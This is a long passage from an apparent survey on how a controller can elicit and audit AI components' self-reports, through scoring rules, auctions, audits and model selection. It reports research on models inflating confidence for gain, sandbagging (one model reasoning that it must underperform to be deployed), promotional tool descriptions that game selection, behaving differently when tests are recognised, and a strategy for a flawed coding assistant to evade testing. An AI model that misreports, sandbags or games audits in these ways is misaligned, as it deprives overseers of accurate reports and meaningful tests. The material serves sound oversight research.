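Many controllers make no payments but give more weight to components with good records. A component or its operator may then report whatever will gain the component the most influence. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) studies this problem for yes-or-no events.

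Suppose the controller multiplies a component's weight by 1 minus half its error after each event. With squared error, a component that estimates a 60% chance keeps 88% of its weight on average if it reports 60% and 80% if it reports 100%. With the absolute difference between report and outcome, it keeps 76% if it reports 60% and 80% if it reports 100%, so exaggerating leaves it with more influence. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that it is easy to design a system that encourages honest reports when the controller's own loss is the squared error. When the loss is the absolute difference, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee doing as well in the long run as the best expert if the experts are selfish, although this is possible if they are honest.

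Freeman and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, treat influence as a fixed total that experts bet with:

new share = old share × (1 + rate × (average error − own error))

The average error is weighted by the experts' shares, so the shares always add up to 1. With squared error, an honest report gives each expert the highest expected share after the next event. Freeman and colleagues prove that their method also does as well as the best expert in the long run, and they extend it to cases where the learner sees only part of the feedback. The proof assumes that experts look only one event ahead. An operator who plans further ahead might accept less influence now to gain more later.

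### Promises backed by wealth

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes another way to handle a long series of decisions, for an agent that cannot work out every consequence of its options. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. For a controller, the hypotheses could be components, and the promises could be their self-reports.

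A bounded rational inductive agent meets two conditions. First, its estimates of its own rewards must not be too high on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the hypothesis's record, which is the total reward received minus the total reward predicted across these tests, falls further and further below zero.

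An auction can produce such an agent. Each component has some wealth and cannot promise more than it owns. The component with the highest promise wins, pays what it promised, and receives the actual reward. Suppose one component promises 0.9 per task but delivers 0.6 on average, while another promises 0.7 and delivers it. The first wins initially but loses an average of 0.3 per task. If it starts with a wealth of 3, then within about ten tasks it can no longer outbid the second component, which breaks even and can continue indefinitely.

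Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance over time, so a component that has run out of wealth eventually gets another test. The total overestimate can't exceed the wealth handed out, and if the allowances shrink quickly enough, the average overestimate per task goes to zero. But if operators can register the same component again under a new name, each registration brings new wealth, which allows more overestimation.

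Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate the theory with bets on remote binary digits of π. At each step the agent can take a known amount or a digit that pays 0 or 1. Following a hypothesis that always recommends the known amount and promises exactly that amount yields the promised reward. Following hypotheses that recommend the digit and promise slightly less than 0.5 yields at least the promised reward on average. If the agent can't predict the digits and meets both conditions for all of these hypotheses, it learns to take the digit when the known amount is below 0.5 and the known amount when it is above 0.5.

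These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no limit on how many tasks the agent needs, and they cover only the immediate reward from each decision. The losses also work by selection, because a component that overpromises loses influence even if its reporting never changes.

### Whether language models respond to incentives

A payment rule that makes honesty optimal works only if the component, its training or its operator responds to it. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether language models bid their true values in second-price auctions, where doing so is optimal. They chose four older models that still made enough mistakes to study. Each auction had three bidders, with values between $0 and $49.

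| Model | Average error, sealed bids | Average error, rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too little on average when they submitted a single sealed bid, and some bids missed the true value by $10 to $20. The errors shrank when the models watched a rising price and chose at each price whether to stay in, although the last bidder left still won the item and paid the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. A prompt that described the possible outcomes also roughly halved the errors, but asking the models to think about their opponents' beliefs made play worse overall.

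The prompts that improved the models' bids did not similarly improve how well their written plans described the strategy. A sound explanation of the rules is therefore poor evidence that a component will follow the best strategy, so an owner should test what components bid.

More capable models already came close to bidding truthfully, though models can still differ. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) reports 30 auction trials with each of two models. One bid its exact value every time. The other usually came close but was exact in only 3.3% of trials. The item went to the right bidder in every trial with both models.

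In both experiments, the prompt told each model what the item was worth to it, but a component bidding for a task must first estimate its own chance of success, as the coding agents in *MarketBench* do. Overestimates cost the models money in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment. If a component sincerely reports 85% but succeeds half the time, it will win a second-price auction against a rival that accurately reports 70%, and lose 0.2 per task on average. The losses give its operator a reason to retrain it or lower its bids, but its reports stay wrong until someone does so.

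Incentives can encourage a component to use information that it has or could learn. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half its tasks and a 30% chance on the rest. Under the RLCR reward, it averages (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45 if it can tell the two kinds apart and reports the right probability for each. If it can't tell them apart, its best report is 60% on every task, which averages 0.36. Training can close this gap only if something in the task or in the model's reasoning distinguishes the two kinds.

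## Recognising inflated and understated reports

A false report can result from honest error or deliberate misstatement. It can also occur because training rewarded the component for sounding sure, or because components with more modest reports got no work and only those with inflated reports stayed in use. These four causes lead to different patterns when the owner changes the conditions under which the component reports.

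### Honest error

A component that misjudges itself has no reason to report differently when the report decides which component gets the task, so its errors should be about as large in a trial with nothing at stake. Its errors may also correlate with features that have little to do with its chance of success.

In *Nudgeability* (2026), researchers inserted words of confidence or doubt into a model's reasoning, then let the model answer the problem or pass it to a tool. Across 18 combinations of open model and task, models passed more problems to the tool after words of doubt than after words of confidence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its decision on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could solve that problem unaided. A component that knew its chances of success and misreported them for gain would have little reason to react this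 way.

### Training that rewarded sounding sure

Many language models learn from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people will prefer. According to *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), standard reward models give higher scores to answers that express high confidence, so training on those scores teaches a model to sound sure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) notes that scoring answers only as right or wrong can also produce confident mistakes.

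The best evidence for this cause comes from comparing the same model before and after a stage of training, on the same tasks and with nothing at stake. *Wired for Overconfidence* recommends this comparison and cites earlier findings that models trained on human preferences are often more overconfident than their pretrained versions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a 2026 analysis by Xie and colleagues in which models that learned to imitate examples tended towards calibrated confidence, while models that learned to maximise a reward became overconfident. An owner who buys work from an outside operator can seldom make the before-and-after comparison, because it requires access to the earlier version of the model.

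### Selection without intent

Reports can also become inflated without any component changing what it reports. Suppose ten components each solve 60% of their tasks, but five always report 60% and five always report 80%. The controller favours components that report higher success rates, and each month the owner replaces a component that got no work with a copy of one that did. After five months, every component reports 80%, and the average overstatement has risen from 10 points to 20.

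An owner who looks only at the current components could mistake inflation caused by selection for an effect of training. If records show that the retired components solved as many tasks as the survivors but rated themselves lower, selection explains at least part of the inflation.

### Deliberate misstatement

The clearest sign of deliberate misstatement is an error that grows when the report determines whether the component gets the task. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, tested for this by having a language model play an agent that is paid for each task it receives, whether or not it succeeds. The user can instead do the task herself at a higher cost, but then she doesn't find out whether the agent would have succeeded.

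One version of the experiment gave the model its true chance of success, so it could not misjudge itself. The model still reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so it rarely understated its chances.

In another version, the model had to estimate its own chance of answering multiple-choice mathematics questions correctly. Arghal and colleagues compared the confidence it reported when asked directly with the confidence it reported in the game.

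| | Asked directly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average overconfidence | 9.6 points | 19.2 points |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Accuracy when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Half of the overconfidence in the game was already present when nothing depended on the report, and the incentive added the rest. A correction fitted on the direct answers would convert a report of 90% or more to about an 87% chance of success, which is 13 points too high for the game. An owner should therefore collect recalibration data while the reports are deciding which component gets the work.

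A new correction would fix the level of the reports but would not restore the lost discrimination. Using the version in which the model knew its chances, Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of what she would gain from an honest agent. She would still lose 71% of that amount even if she knew exactly how often the model misreports.

Their theory explains why concern for its reputation doesn't keep an agent honest in this two-round game. If the user believes that every high report is honest, she blames a failure on bad luck, so a bluff doesn't harm the agent's reputation. Over many tasks, however, a controller's records would show that the component fails more often than its reports imply.

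Mentioning the stakes can change a component's reports even if it isn't trying to win tasks, because models react to wording. A better test also reverses the incentive by announcing that the lowest report will win. A component that inflates its reports to win tasks should then lower them, whereas honest errors should not consistently shift in the rewarded direction.

Neither test shows whether the component or its operator is responsible. If the model is openly available, the owner can run a copy. If the copy reports 60% and the operator's service reports 85% on the same tasks, something the operator added, such as its instructions to the model, caused the difference.

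### Edited tool descriptions

A general description can also be misleading, and it is often the only information a controller has when it reads an agent card or a list of tools. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how much a description's wording affects which tool a model calls. They took requests that one tool could handle, added a second tool that worked identically, and edited only the second tool's description. They ran each request with the tools in both orders and counted how often the model called each tool correctly.

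The strongest edit combined several kinds of promotional and explanatory text. With this edit, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly on 75.6% of requests and the original on 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1, compared with about 11 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models completed about as many requests as before, so an owner who tracked only the success rate would not have noticed the shift.

The effect was smaller across a wider group of ten models. The edited tool had an average correct usage rate of 56.3%, compared with 18.3% for the original. The order in which the tools are listed also matters. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool on 80.2% of requests and the second on 13.6%, so a fair comparison has to test both orders.

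*ToolTweak* (2025) later recreated the comparison and confirmed the effect. Models called the edited tools just under 6.5 times as often as the originals. After a neutral paraphrase of the descriptions, models called the edited tools slightly less often than the originals. An owner can use the same paraphrasing as a test. If it changes the controller's choice between two tools, the wording probably decided the original choice.

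In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested two of Faghih and colleagues' edits on GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The edits raised the edited tool's share of choices by 38 to 49 percentage points. Praise that made no checkable claim raised the praised tool's share from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. Adding a specification that the controller could verify raised a tool's share no more than adding a single superlative did.

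Praise sometimes led the models to choose a tool that could not do the job. When a tool's numeric limit was too small for the request, nano chose it 51% of the time with praise and 16% without. Neither model chose a tool that lacked the required region or language, with or without praise. Listing the limits in separate fields, with no promotional text, raised nano's correct choices on the numeric cases from 49% to 88%, but this helps only if the listed limits are true.

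In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) also found that a clear requirement can matter more than how a tool is presented. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When a request required copying an email to a second person and only one tool could do that, all five models chose it, even when it was listed second. When either tool would do, renaming the input field for the recipient could cut a tool's share to between 1% and 10%. A developer could lose or gain most of the traffic through a field name, without making any claim about quality.

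An edit to a tool's description that gets the tool selected more often is weak evidence of the developer's intent. The developer may have written an enthusiastic description in good faith, or tested many versions and kept the one that got the tool selected most often. The revision history is more informative, particularly if the claims became stronger after the tool lost traffic, without any change to the tool.

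Wang's model of the incentives explains why such claims may spread. Each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but if they all add it, their shares of traffic return to where they started. In a registry with two tools, adding praise is worthwhile until it costs a provider more than 82 to 92% of its fair share of traffic, depending on the model that selects the tool.

### Bids and self-knowledge in a simulated labour market

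A low price can win work as well as a strong claim can. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, studied this in a simulated labour market that they first released in December 2025. In each round, an agent either bids on jobs or trains one of its skills. No participant can see an agent's true skill, including the agent itself, but everyone can see its reputation for each type of job, which depends on past performance. The platform scores a bid as follows, then adds some random variation:

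score = reputation^0.6 × (budget / price)^0.4

An agent with a reputation of 0.8 that asks for 90% of the budget scores 0.91. One with a reputation of 0.6 that asks for 55% scores 0.93, so the agent with the lower reputation scores higher.

Underbidding worked in a market with eight language models. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the work, 15.0%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2% and winning bids that averaged 74%. When the platform revealed past winning prices, agents undercut one another, and in the main experiment they also trained less. Paying for quality instead of paying a flat fee roughly doubled the clients' average benefit across the market versions tested.

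Chiu and colleagues also tested whether self-knowledge helps an agent compete. They prompted some agents to compare their public reputation with evidence from recent rounds. An agent that keeps losing at prices that suit its rating might conclude that its rating is too high. These prompts raised average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%. Prompts to consider rivals or plan ahead had smaller effects, of about three percentage points each.

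Agents with all three prompts won 14.3% of the work, while agents told to reason step by step won 9.7%, although the agents with all three prompts had a slightly lower average reputation. Self-knowledge helped them choose jobs and prices, which benefits the agent but may not benefit the client. The bids were prices, so the simulation does not show whether these agents would have made false claims about their skills.

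### Understated reports

A component can gain from looking worse if that gets it a task it prefers. Bailey (2026), in *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets*, proves this for markets in which both sides rank each other, such as students and schools. Bailey's main example works the same way with tasks and components:

1. Task 1 ranks component A first, and task 2 ranks component B first. A would rather have task 2, and B would rather have task 1.
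2. Each task goes to its first choice, so A gets task 1 and B gets task 2.
3. If A deliberately looks unsuited to task 1, that task also ranks B first.
4. B now has offers from both tasks and keeps task 1, so task 2 goes to A.

A gets the task it wanted without misstating its own preferences. An assignment is stable if no task and component would both prefer each other to what they got. Bailey proves that the side making the offers can't gain by misstating its preferences, but that some member of the receiving side can whenever more than one stable assignment exists. In Chiu and colleagues' market, the jobs make the offers, so the agents are on the side that can gain.

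A low report can also hide a failure, because if the controller gives the task to another component, there is no record of how the first would have done. In Arghal and colleagues' game, a low report benefits an agent only if the user believes that fewer than half of agents are honest. Training can teach understatement too. Tan and colleagues' heavier penalties led models to give up and report no confidence.

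Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, is hard to detect from calibration because a component's reports can still match its results. For example, a component that could solve 80% of its tasks might solve only 40% and report 40%.

Much of the early evidence came from models that researchers had told to underperform, which shows that a model can underperform but not that it would choose to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes a more informative experiment, in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

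*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts designed to heighten a model's awareness of being tested increased strategic underperformance, except in coding, where models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but then produced correct code. A stated intention to underperform is therefore not enough to show that a component held back, so the owner also has to compare its results.

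*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) offers a standard for that comparison. The researchers trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password that gave no help with the task. They counted a model as sandbagging only if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher with the password and the difference was statistically significant on 100 samples. An owner can run the same 100 tasks with and without a mention of the stakes and look at the tasks where the outcome changed. If the component solves 15 tasks only without the mention and 3 only with it, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Models trained with a password are an imperfect stand-in for a model that decides to underperform for its own reasons.

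Neuropsychologists use another test to identify patients who feign memory loss or other symptoms. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 12 or lower would occur by chance less than once in 500 tests and suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

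A component that favours certain answer positions may be sandbagging. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B chose option E or F for 58% of its answers when told to underperform. An owner could compare a component's spread of answers across the options with its usual pattern, but a stronger model might hold back more subtly, for instance by missing only the hardest questions it can solve.

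### Why accurate confidence does not show shared aims

A component may pass all these checks and still serve interests other than the owner's. Suppose a coding component reports a 90% chance that its fixes will pass their software tests, and 90% do. Its operator also sells a database service, and the component adds calls to that service wherever the software tests allow it. The reports are still accurate because they predict only whether the fixes will pass.

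Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, treat capability and alignment as independent because a failure of either can produce the same behaviour. A self-driving car may take the motorway because it gives no weight to its passenger's preference for the seafront, which is a failure of alignment, or because it miscalculated the route, which is a failure of capability.

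In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when it is rational to delegate to an agent whose aims differ from one's own. They consider the accuracy of the agent's beliefs, the alignment of its values, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it.

Handing every possible decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment, meaning that an owner who knew the agent's beliefs and values would agree with its preference between any two actions. A record of accurate confidence on bug fixes is far from enough to establish that.

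Delegating one kind of decision requires much less, and may not even require calibration. In one of their examples, a person who gives rain a 50% chance can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. An agent with the same aims says either 60% or 40%, and the person believes that it always rains after 60% and never after 40%. At a price of $0.50, the agent buys only when it will rain and earns $0.25 on average, while the person deciding alone would earn nothing. The person does at least as well by delegating at any price, although the agent is badly underconfident.

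But better information does not always make up for different aims. In another example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to hold −$5, $3 or $8, or leave it closed. Opening it is worth $2 on average. Bob learns one amount that the box does not hold. If he shared her aims, his choices would earn her $2.33 on average. But he values opening the box at either $4 more or $3 less than she does, with equal probability. This lowers her average to $1.92, which is less than the $2 she would get by opening it herself, so she should decide for herself. The scores in the paper show a wider gap but lead to the same decision.

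Reach can justify delegation even when Bob knows no more than Alice. In a third example, Alice can choose among three boxes and earns $0.67 per box on average. Bob can choose among those three and two better ones, and averages $1.90. He could keep up to $1.23 per box without leaving Alice worse off. A component with a private database may offer a controller a similar advantage. Greater reach can also bring worse options, since a component that can change a live database has more ways both to fix a bug and to cause damage.

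## Auditing claims against results

A controller can catch a false claim by comparing it with results, but getting those results may require someone to review a patch by hand or pay for extra test tasks. If the controller can't check every claim, it has to decide which ones to check and what happens to a component that fails a check.

### Which claims to audit

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies this problem using the example of a home exam that students grade themselves. The teacher can make some students retake the exam under supervision. Students want high grades, and the teacher wants each grade to match the student's true competence, a number between 0 and 1. For a controller, competence could be a component's success rate on one type of task, and the grade could set the component's fee or monthly quota of work.

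Their rule has a cutoff g and a largest penalty x:

1. A component that claims g or less gets the grade g without an audit.
2. The controller audits a higher claim t with probability (t − g) / (t + x).
3. If there is no audit, or the audit confirms the claim, the component gets the grade t.
4. If the audit contradicts the claim, the component gets −x.

Suppose g = 0.5 and a component claims 0.9. If the only penalty is withholding the grade (x = 0), the controller audits the claim with probability 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. If the controller can also impose a fine as large as the top grade (x = 1), the probability falls to 0.4 / 1.9, or 21%. Lower claims need fewer audits. For a claim of 0.6, the probability is 17% with x = 0 and 6% with x = 1.

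A false claim above the cutoff always earns g on average. With audit probability q, the component gets t if it escapes the audit and −x if it doesn't:

(1 − q) × t − q × x = t − q × (t + x) = t − (t − g) = g

An honest component gets at least g, so it never gains by lying. A component with a true rate of 0.6 gets 0.6 by being honest and averages 0.5 by claiming 0.9, whatever the size of the penalty. A component with a true rate of 0.3 gets 0.5 whether it lies or not, but auditing slightly more often than the formula requires makes honesty the better choice.

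With less auditing, weak components get better grades than they deserve. The table is based on the assumptions that true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that all components are honest.

| Cutoff g | Average excess in grades | Claims audited, x = 0 | Claims audited, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 0.03 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 15% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 0.28 | 3% | 2% |

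Real populations can be easier to audit because fewer members are at the extremes. For the distribution of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that auditing 20% of students keeps the average excess below 5% of the grade, even with x = 0.

The paper also proves that no rule offers a better tradeoff than the cutoff rule, provided that honesty is always a best strategy, honest components never get less than their true competence, and no grade is below −x. For any such rule, let g be the most that a liar can earn on average. Honest components must get at least g, or they would lie, so the rule overgrades weak components at least as much as the cutoff rule does. A component that honestly claims t must also get at least t when there is no audit. To keep a liar who claims t from earning more than g on average, the controller must therefore audit that claim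 with probability at least (t − g) / (t + x).

An owner who doesn't know how success rates are distributed can use the other components' claims to set each component's cutoff. No component can then influence its own cutoff, and with 100 components the average excess is at most 0.01 above the owner's target.

The rule doesn't work for a controller that gives every task to the component with the highest grade. Meir and colleagues note that it can be used to allocate work only if a component's share depends on its own report and not on competition. Suppose g = 0.5, x = 0, and one component has a true rate of 0.6 while another has a grade of 0.7. The first component gets no tasks if it reports its true rate, but if it reports 0.9, it avoids the audit 56% of the time and, when it does, gets every task.

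### When honest components can fail an audit

We have assumed so far that an audit reveals a component's exact success rate. If the audit is a single task, though, a component that succeeds 90% of the time scores either 1 or 0. Its honest claim of 0.9 never matches that score, so the cutoff rule would punish it every time it was audited.

For noisy audits, Meir and colleagues require only that an honest component get at least its true competence on average. Their simplest rule audits a claim t with probability t. Without an audit, the grade is t + 0.25. With one, it is 1.25 for a success and −0.75 for a failure. If the true success rate is p, the average grade is:

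0.25 + 2pt − t²

A component's average grade is highest when it claims its true rate (t = p), because the audits and unaudited grades together form a proper scoring rule. A component with a true rate of 0.6 averages 0.61 if it claims 0.6 and 0.52 if it claims 0.9. It can't gain by failing an audit on purpose, since a better result always gets a better grade.

Enforcing honesty takes many more audits when the audits are noisy. This rule audits 90% of claims of 0.9. With exact audits, the cutoff rule would need to audit only 39% of them for the same maximum penalty and the same largest excess. If true rates are spread evenly, 50% of all claims are audited with noisy audits and 19% with exact ones. Other versions of the noisy rule audit less often but impose larger penalties, and Meir and colleagues have no proof that any of them uses as few audits as possible.

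An owner who knows how many components perform at each level, but not which ones, can use that count to deter exaggeration. Suppose two of five components solve 90% of their tasks and three solve 60%. If three components claim 90%, the owner audits all three. Any component that exaggerates then triggers its own audit, so the only stable outcome is that all five are honest and the owner audits none. Meir and colleagues call this a toy mechanism because it requires an exact count of the components at each level.

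### How long a track record has to be

The controller can reduce the noise by judging a claim on many tasks instead of one. Suppose a component claims to solve 80% of its tasks, but the owner suspects the true figure is 70%. Each success favours 80% by a factor of 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14, and each failure favours 70% by a factor of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. These factors multiply from task to task. If the owner is right, the evidence will favour 70% by 20 to 1 after about 110 tasks on average.

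Comparing two components takes longer because both records are noisy. If one solves 80% of tasks and the other 70%, a standard significance test needs about 290 tasks from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After ten tasks each, the weaker component has the better record 22% of the time, and the two tie 18% of the time.

An owner who can check only some of the outcomes should choose carefully which ones to check. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that routes prompts among language models and has a person or a stronger model judge a fixed number of the answers. Each time a model has handled a set number of prompts, the controller picks one of that model's past prompts to check. It picks the one that would most reduce its uncertainty, which is roughly the one least like those it has already checked.

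A controller that checks only the latest answer could miss whole types of task. If every tenth request happens to be a bug fix and the controller checks every tenth answer, it learns nothing about other tasks. Wei and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average loss per task that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of checks, so halving the limit takes four times as many checks.

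### Updated models and unused components

A track record describes the version of the component that produced it. Suppose a component solved 160 of 200 tasks before an update and 12 of 20 after it. Pooling all the results gives 78%, which mostly describes the old version. Using only the new results gives 60%, but that is based on just 20 tasks. A compromise is to count each old result as a tenth of a new one, which gives (16 + 12) / (20 + 20) = 70%. The right weight depends on how much past updates have changed that component.

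An outside operator may also update a component without announcing it. The controller can check for this by comparing recent results with the longer record. A component that still solves 80% of its tasks has less than a 1% chance of solving 32 or fewer out of 50, so a result that poor is a good reason to start a new record.

The controller also lacks results from the components it doesn't choose. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner sees only the result of the option it picks. Suppose component G solves 70% of its tasks. Component H would solve 80%, but by bad luck it solved only 5 of its first 10. A controller that always picks the component with the better record never uses H again, so H's record stays at 50%.

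Assigning a small share of tasks at random fixes this. If H gets 50 of the next 1,000 tasks, it will solve about 40 of them, and its record will rise to about 45 out of 60, or 75%. The controller can then switch to H and solve ten more tasks in every hundred. If H solved only 50% of its tasks, the experiment would lower the system's success rate by one percentage point while it lasted.

Random assignment also makes records easier to compare. A component that solves 90% of easy bugs may be worse than one that solves 70% of hard ones, but randomly assigned tasks have the same mix of difficulty on average. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022) corrects for how components were selected by dividing each result by the component's known chance of being selected, as the randomised payments for forecasts do.

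How often the controller should choose at random depends on how close the components' success rates are. *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan, 2020) gives the best share of random choices at task n as 5K / (Δ² × n), capped at 100%, where K is the number of options and Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and the others. For two components whose success rates differ by ten points, this means choosing at random for the first 1,000 tasks, then reducing the share to 10% by task 10,000. But the owner doesn't know the gap in advance, and the formula assumes that the components never change. If operators keep updating their models, a small constant share is safer.

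### Regret balancing

Some components are themselves learning algorithms, so their current success rate is a poor guide to how well they will do later. Such a component can instead come with a claim about its regret, which is the total reward it misses compared with always making the best choice. For example, its designer might claim that its regret after n tasks will be at most 2√n. This bound allows an average regret of up to 0.2 per task over the first 100 tasks, but only 0.02 over the first 10,000.

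The original method, by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, estimates each learner's regret from its results and gives the next task to the learner with the lowest estimate. Suppose the controller estimates that the best possible choices would earn 0.9 per task. Learner A has earned 72 on 90 tasks, so its estimated regret is 81 − 72 = 9. Learner B has earned 12 on 20 tasks, so its estimated regret is 18 − 12 = 6. B gets the next task even though its average is lower, because the controller has tried it less. If B keeps doing badly, its estimated regret soon exceeds A's. The method never drops a learner, and it needs a valid limit on the best learner's regret as an input.

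Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, let each learner come with its own claim, which may be false:

1. The controller gives the next task to the learner with the lowest claimed regret for the number of tasks it has done so far.
2. It records the reward.
3. It drops any learner whose claim is inconsistent with another learner's results.

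Suppose component A claims a regret of at most 2√n after n tasks and component B claims at most 6√n. A controller that keeps the claimed totals equal gives A nine times as many tasks as B. After 1,000 tasks, A has done 900 and B 100, so each claim allows a total regret of 60. A has averaged 0.55 per task and B 0.80.

If A's claim is true, the best possible average is at most A's own average plus its claimed loss, 0.55 + 60/900 = 0.62. A margin of 0.03 for chance raises this limit to 0.65. B's results show that the best possible average is at least 0.80 minus a margin of, say, 0.10, or 0.70. These bounds contradict each other, so the controller drops A.

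A learner whose claim is true will very probably pass this test. If all the claims are true, the total regret is at most about the lowest claimed regret times the number of learners. False claims add to the loss, but if a learner falls far short of its claim, the controller drops it early and the extra loss hardly grows after that. These guarantees require at least one claim to be true.

The test detects false claims rather than poor performance. B could have averaged 0.55 without contradicting its claim, which allowed a loss of 0.6 per task. However, the controller gives B fewer tasks because its claim is modest. An operator who wants more tasks therefore has a reason to claim a low regret and collect work until the controller detects the false claim. Pacchiano and colleagues analyse claims that turn out to be wrong, but not claims chosen to win work.

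Later methods do not use the learners' claims. *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees* (2023) works out a suitable limit for each learner from that learner's results as they come in. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) compared a method of this kind with one that drops learners based on their theoretical limits, and found that the data-driven method did far better. A controller with enough results may not need the learners' claims.

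### Audits that a component can recognise

An audit is informative only if the component works the same way when nobody is checking. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. A component can also behave differently under test without anyone intending it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to breed digital organisms that reproduced slowly. They measured the organisms' reproduction rate during test periods, and the organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time.

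Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, analyse an agent whose aims differ from its owner's and that knows it may be tested. If the agent can recognise the tests, it behaves well until it has passed and then does as it likes, so the tests are worthless. Their remedy is for the owner to reset the agent's memory before each task (imperfect recall) and make the tests look like real work. The agent then has to behave well with the same probability every time.

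Suppose the agent gains R from doing a real task its own way, loses 1 from doing it the owner's way, and gets nothing if the owner doesn't deploy it. The owner deploys it only if it behaves well in all N tests. The agent's best probability of behaving well is:

p = N / (N + 1) × R / (R + 1)

With R = 9, the results are:

| Tests | Chance of behaving well on each task | Chance of passing every test |
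|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 13% |
| 100 | 89% | 0.001% |

The agent behaves better as the number of tests grows, but never well enough to keep passing. To keep passing, it would have to do what the owner wants nearly all the time, and a deployment like that would be worth nothing to it.

An agent that loses nothing by behaving well is harder to catch. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that aims to insert security flaws and takes 1,000 tests before 10,000 real uses. If it loses nothing by writing secure code, its best strategy is to insert a flaw in about one in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, after which it inserts about ten flaws. More tests would barely change its chance of passing but would reduce the number of flaws. An owner who initially thought the assistant was 50% likely to be bad should still think it 27%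 likely after it passes. If the owner had instead assumed that a bad assistant would insert flaws in a fixed 1% of tasks, that probability would have fallen below 1 in 20,000.

Tests can expose a misaligned agent without perfectly copying real work. Chen and colleagues prove that a large number of tests will do so if every clue the agent might see in real work also has some minimum chance of appearing in a test. If a clue appears only in real work, such as a live customer account, the agent can behave well until it sees that clue, and adding more tests of the same kind makes no difference.

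The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-deployment tests indicate AI systems are losing several of the properties that let people monitor them. Part of the difficulty is that models can recognise tests. Anthropic found internal signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). That figure doesn't show whether this made the model behave better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little estimate of the effect's direction or size.

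One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark. The older Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without the statement and 53% with it. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

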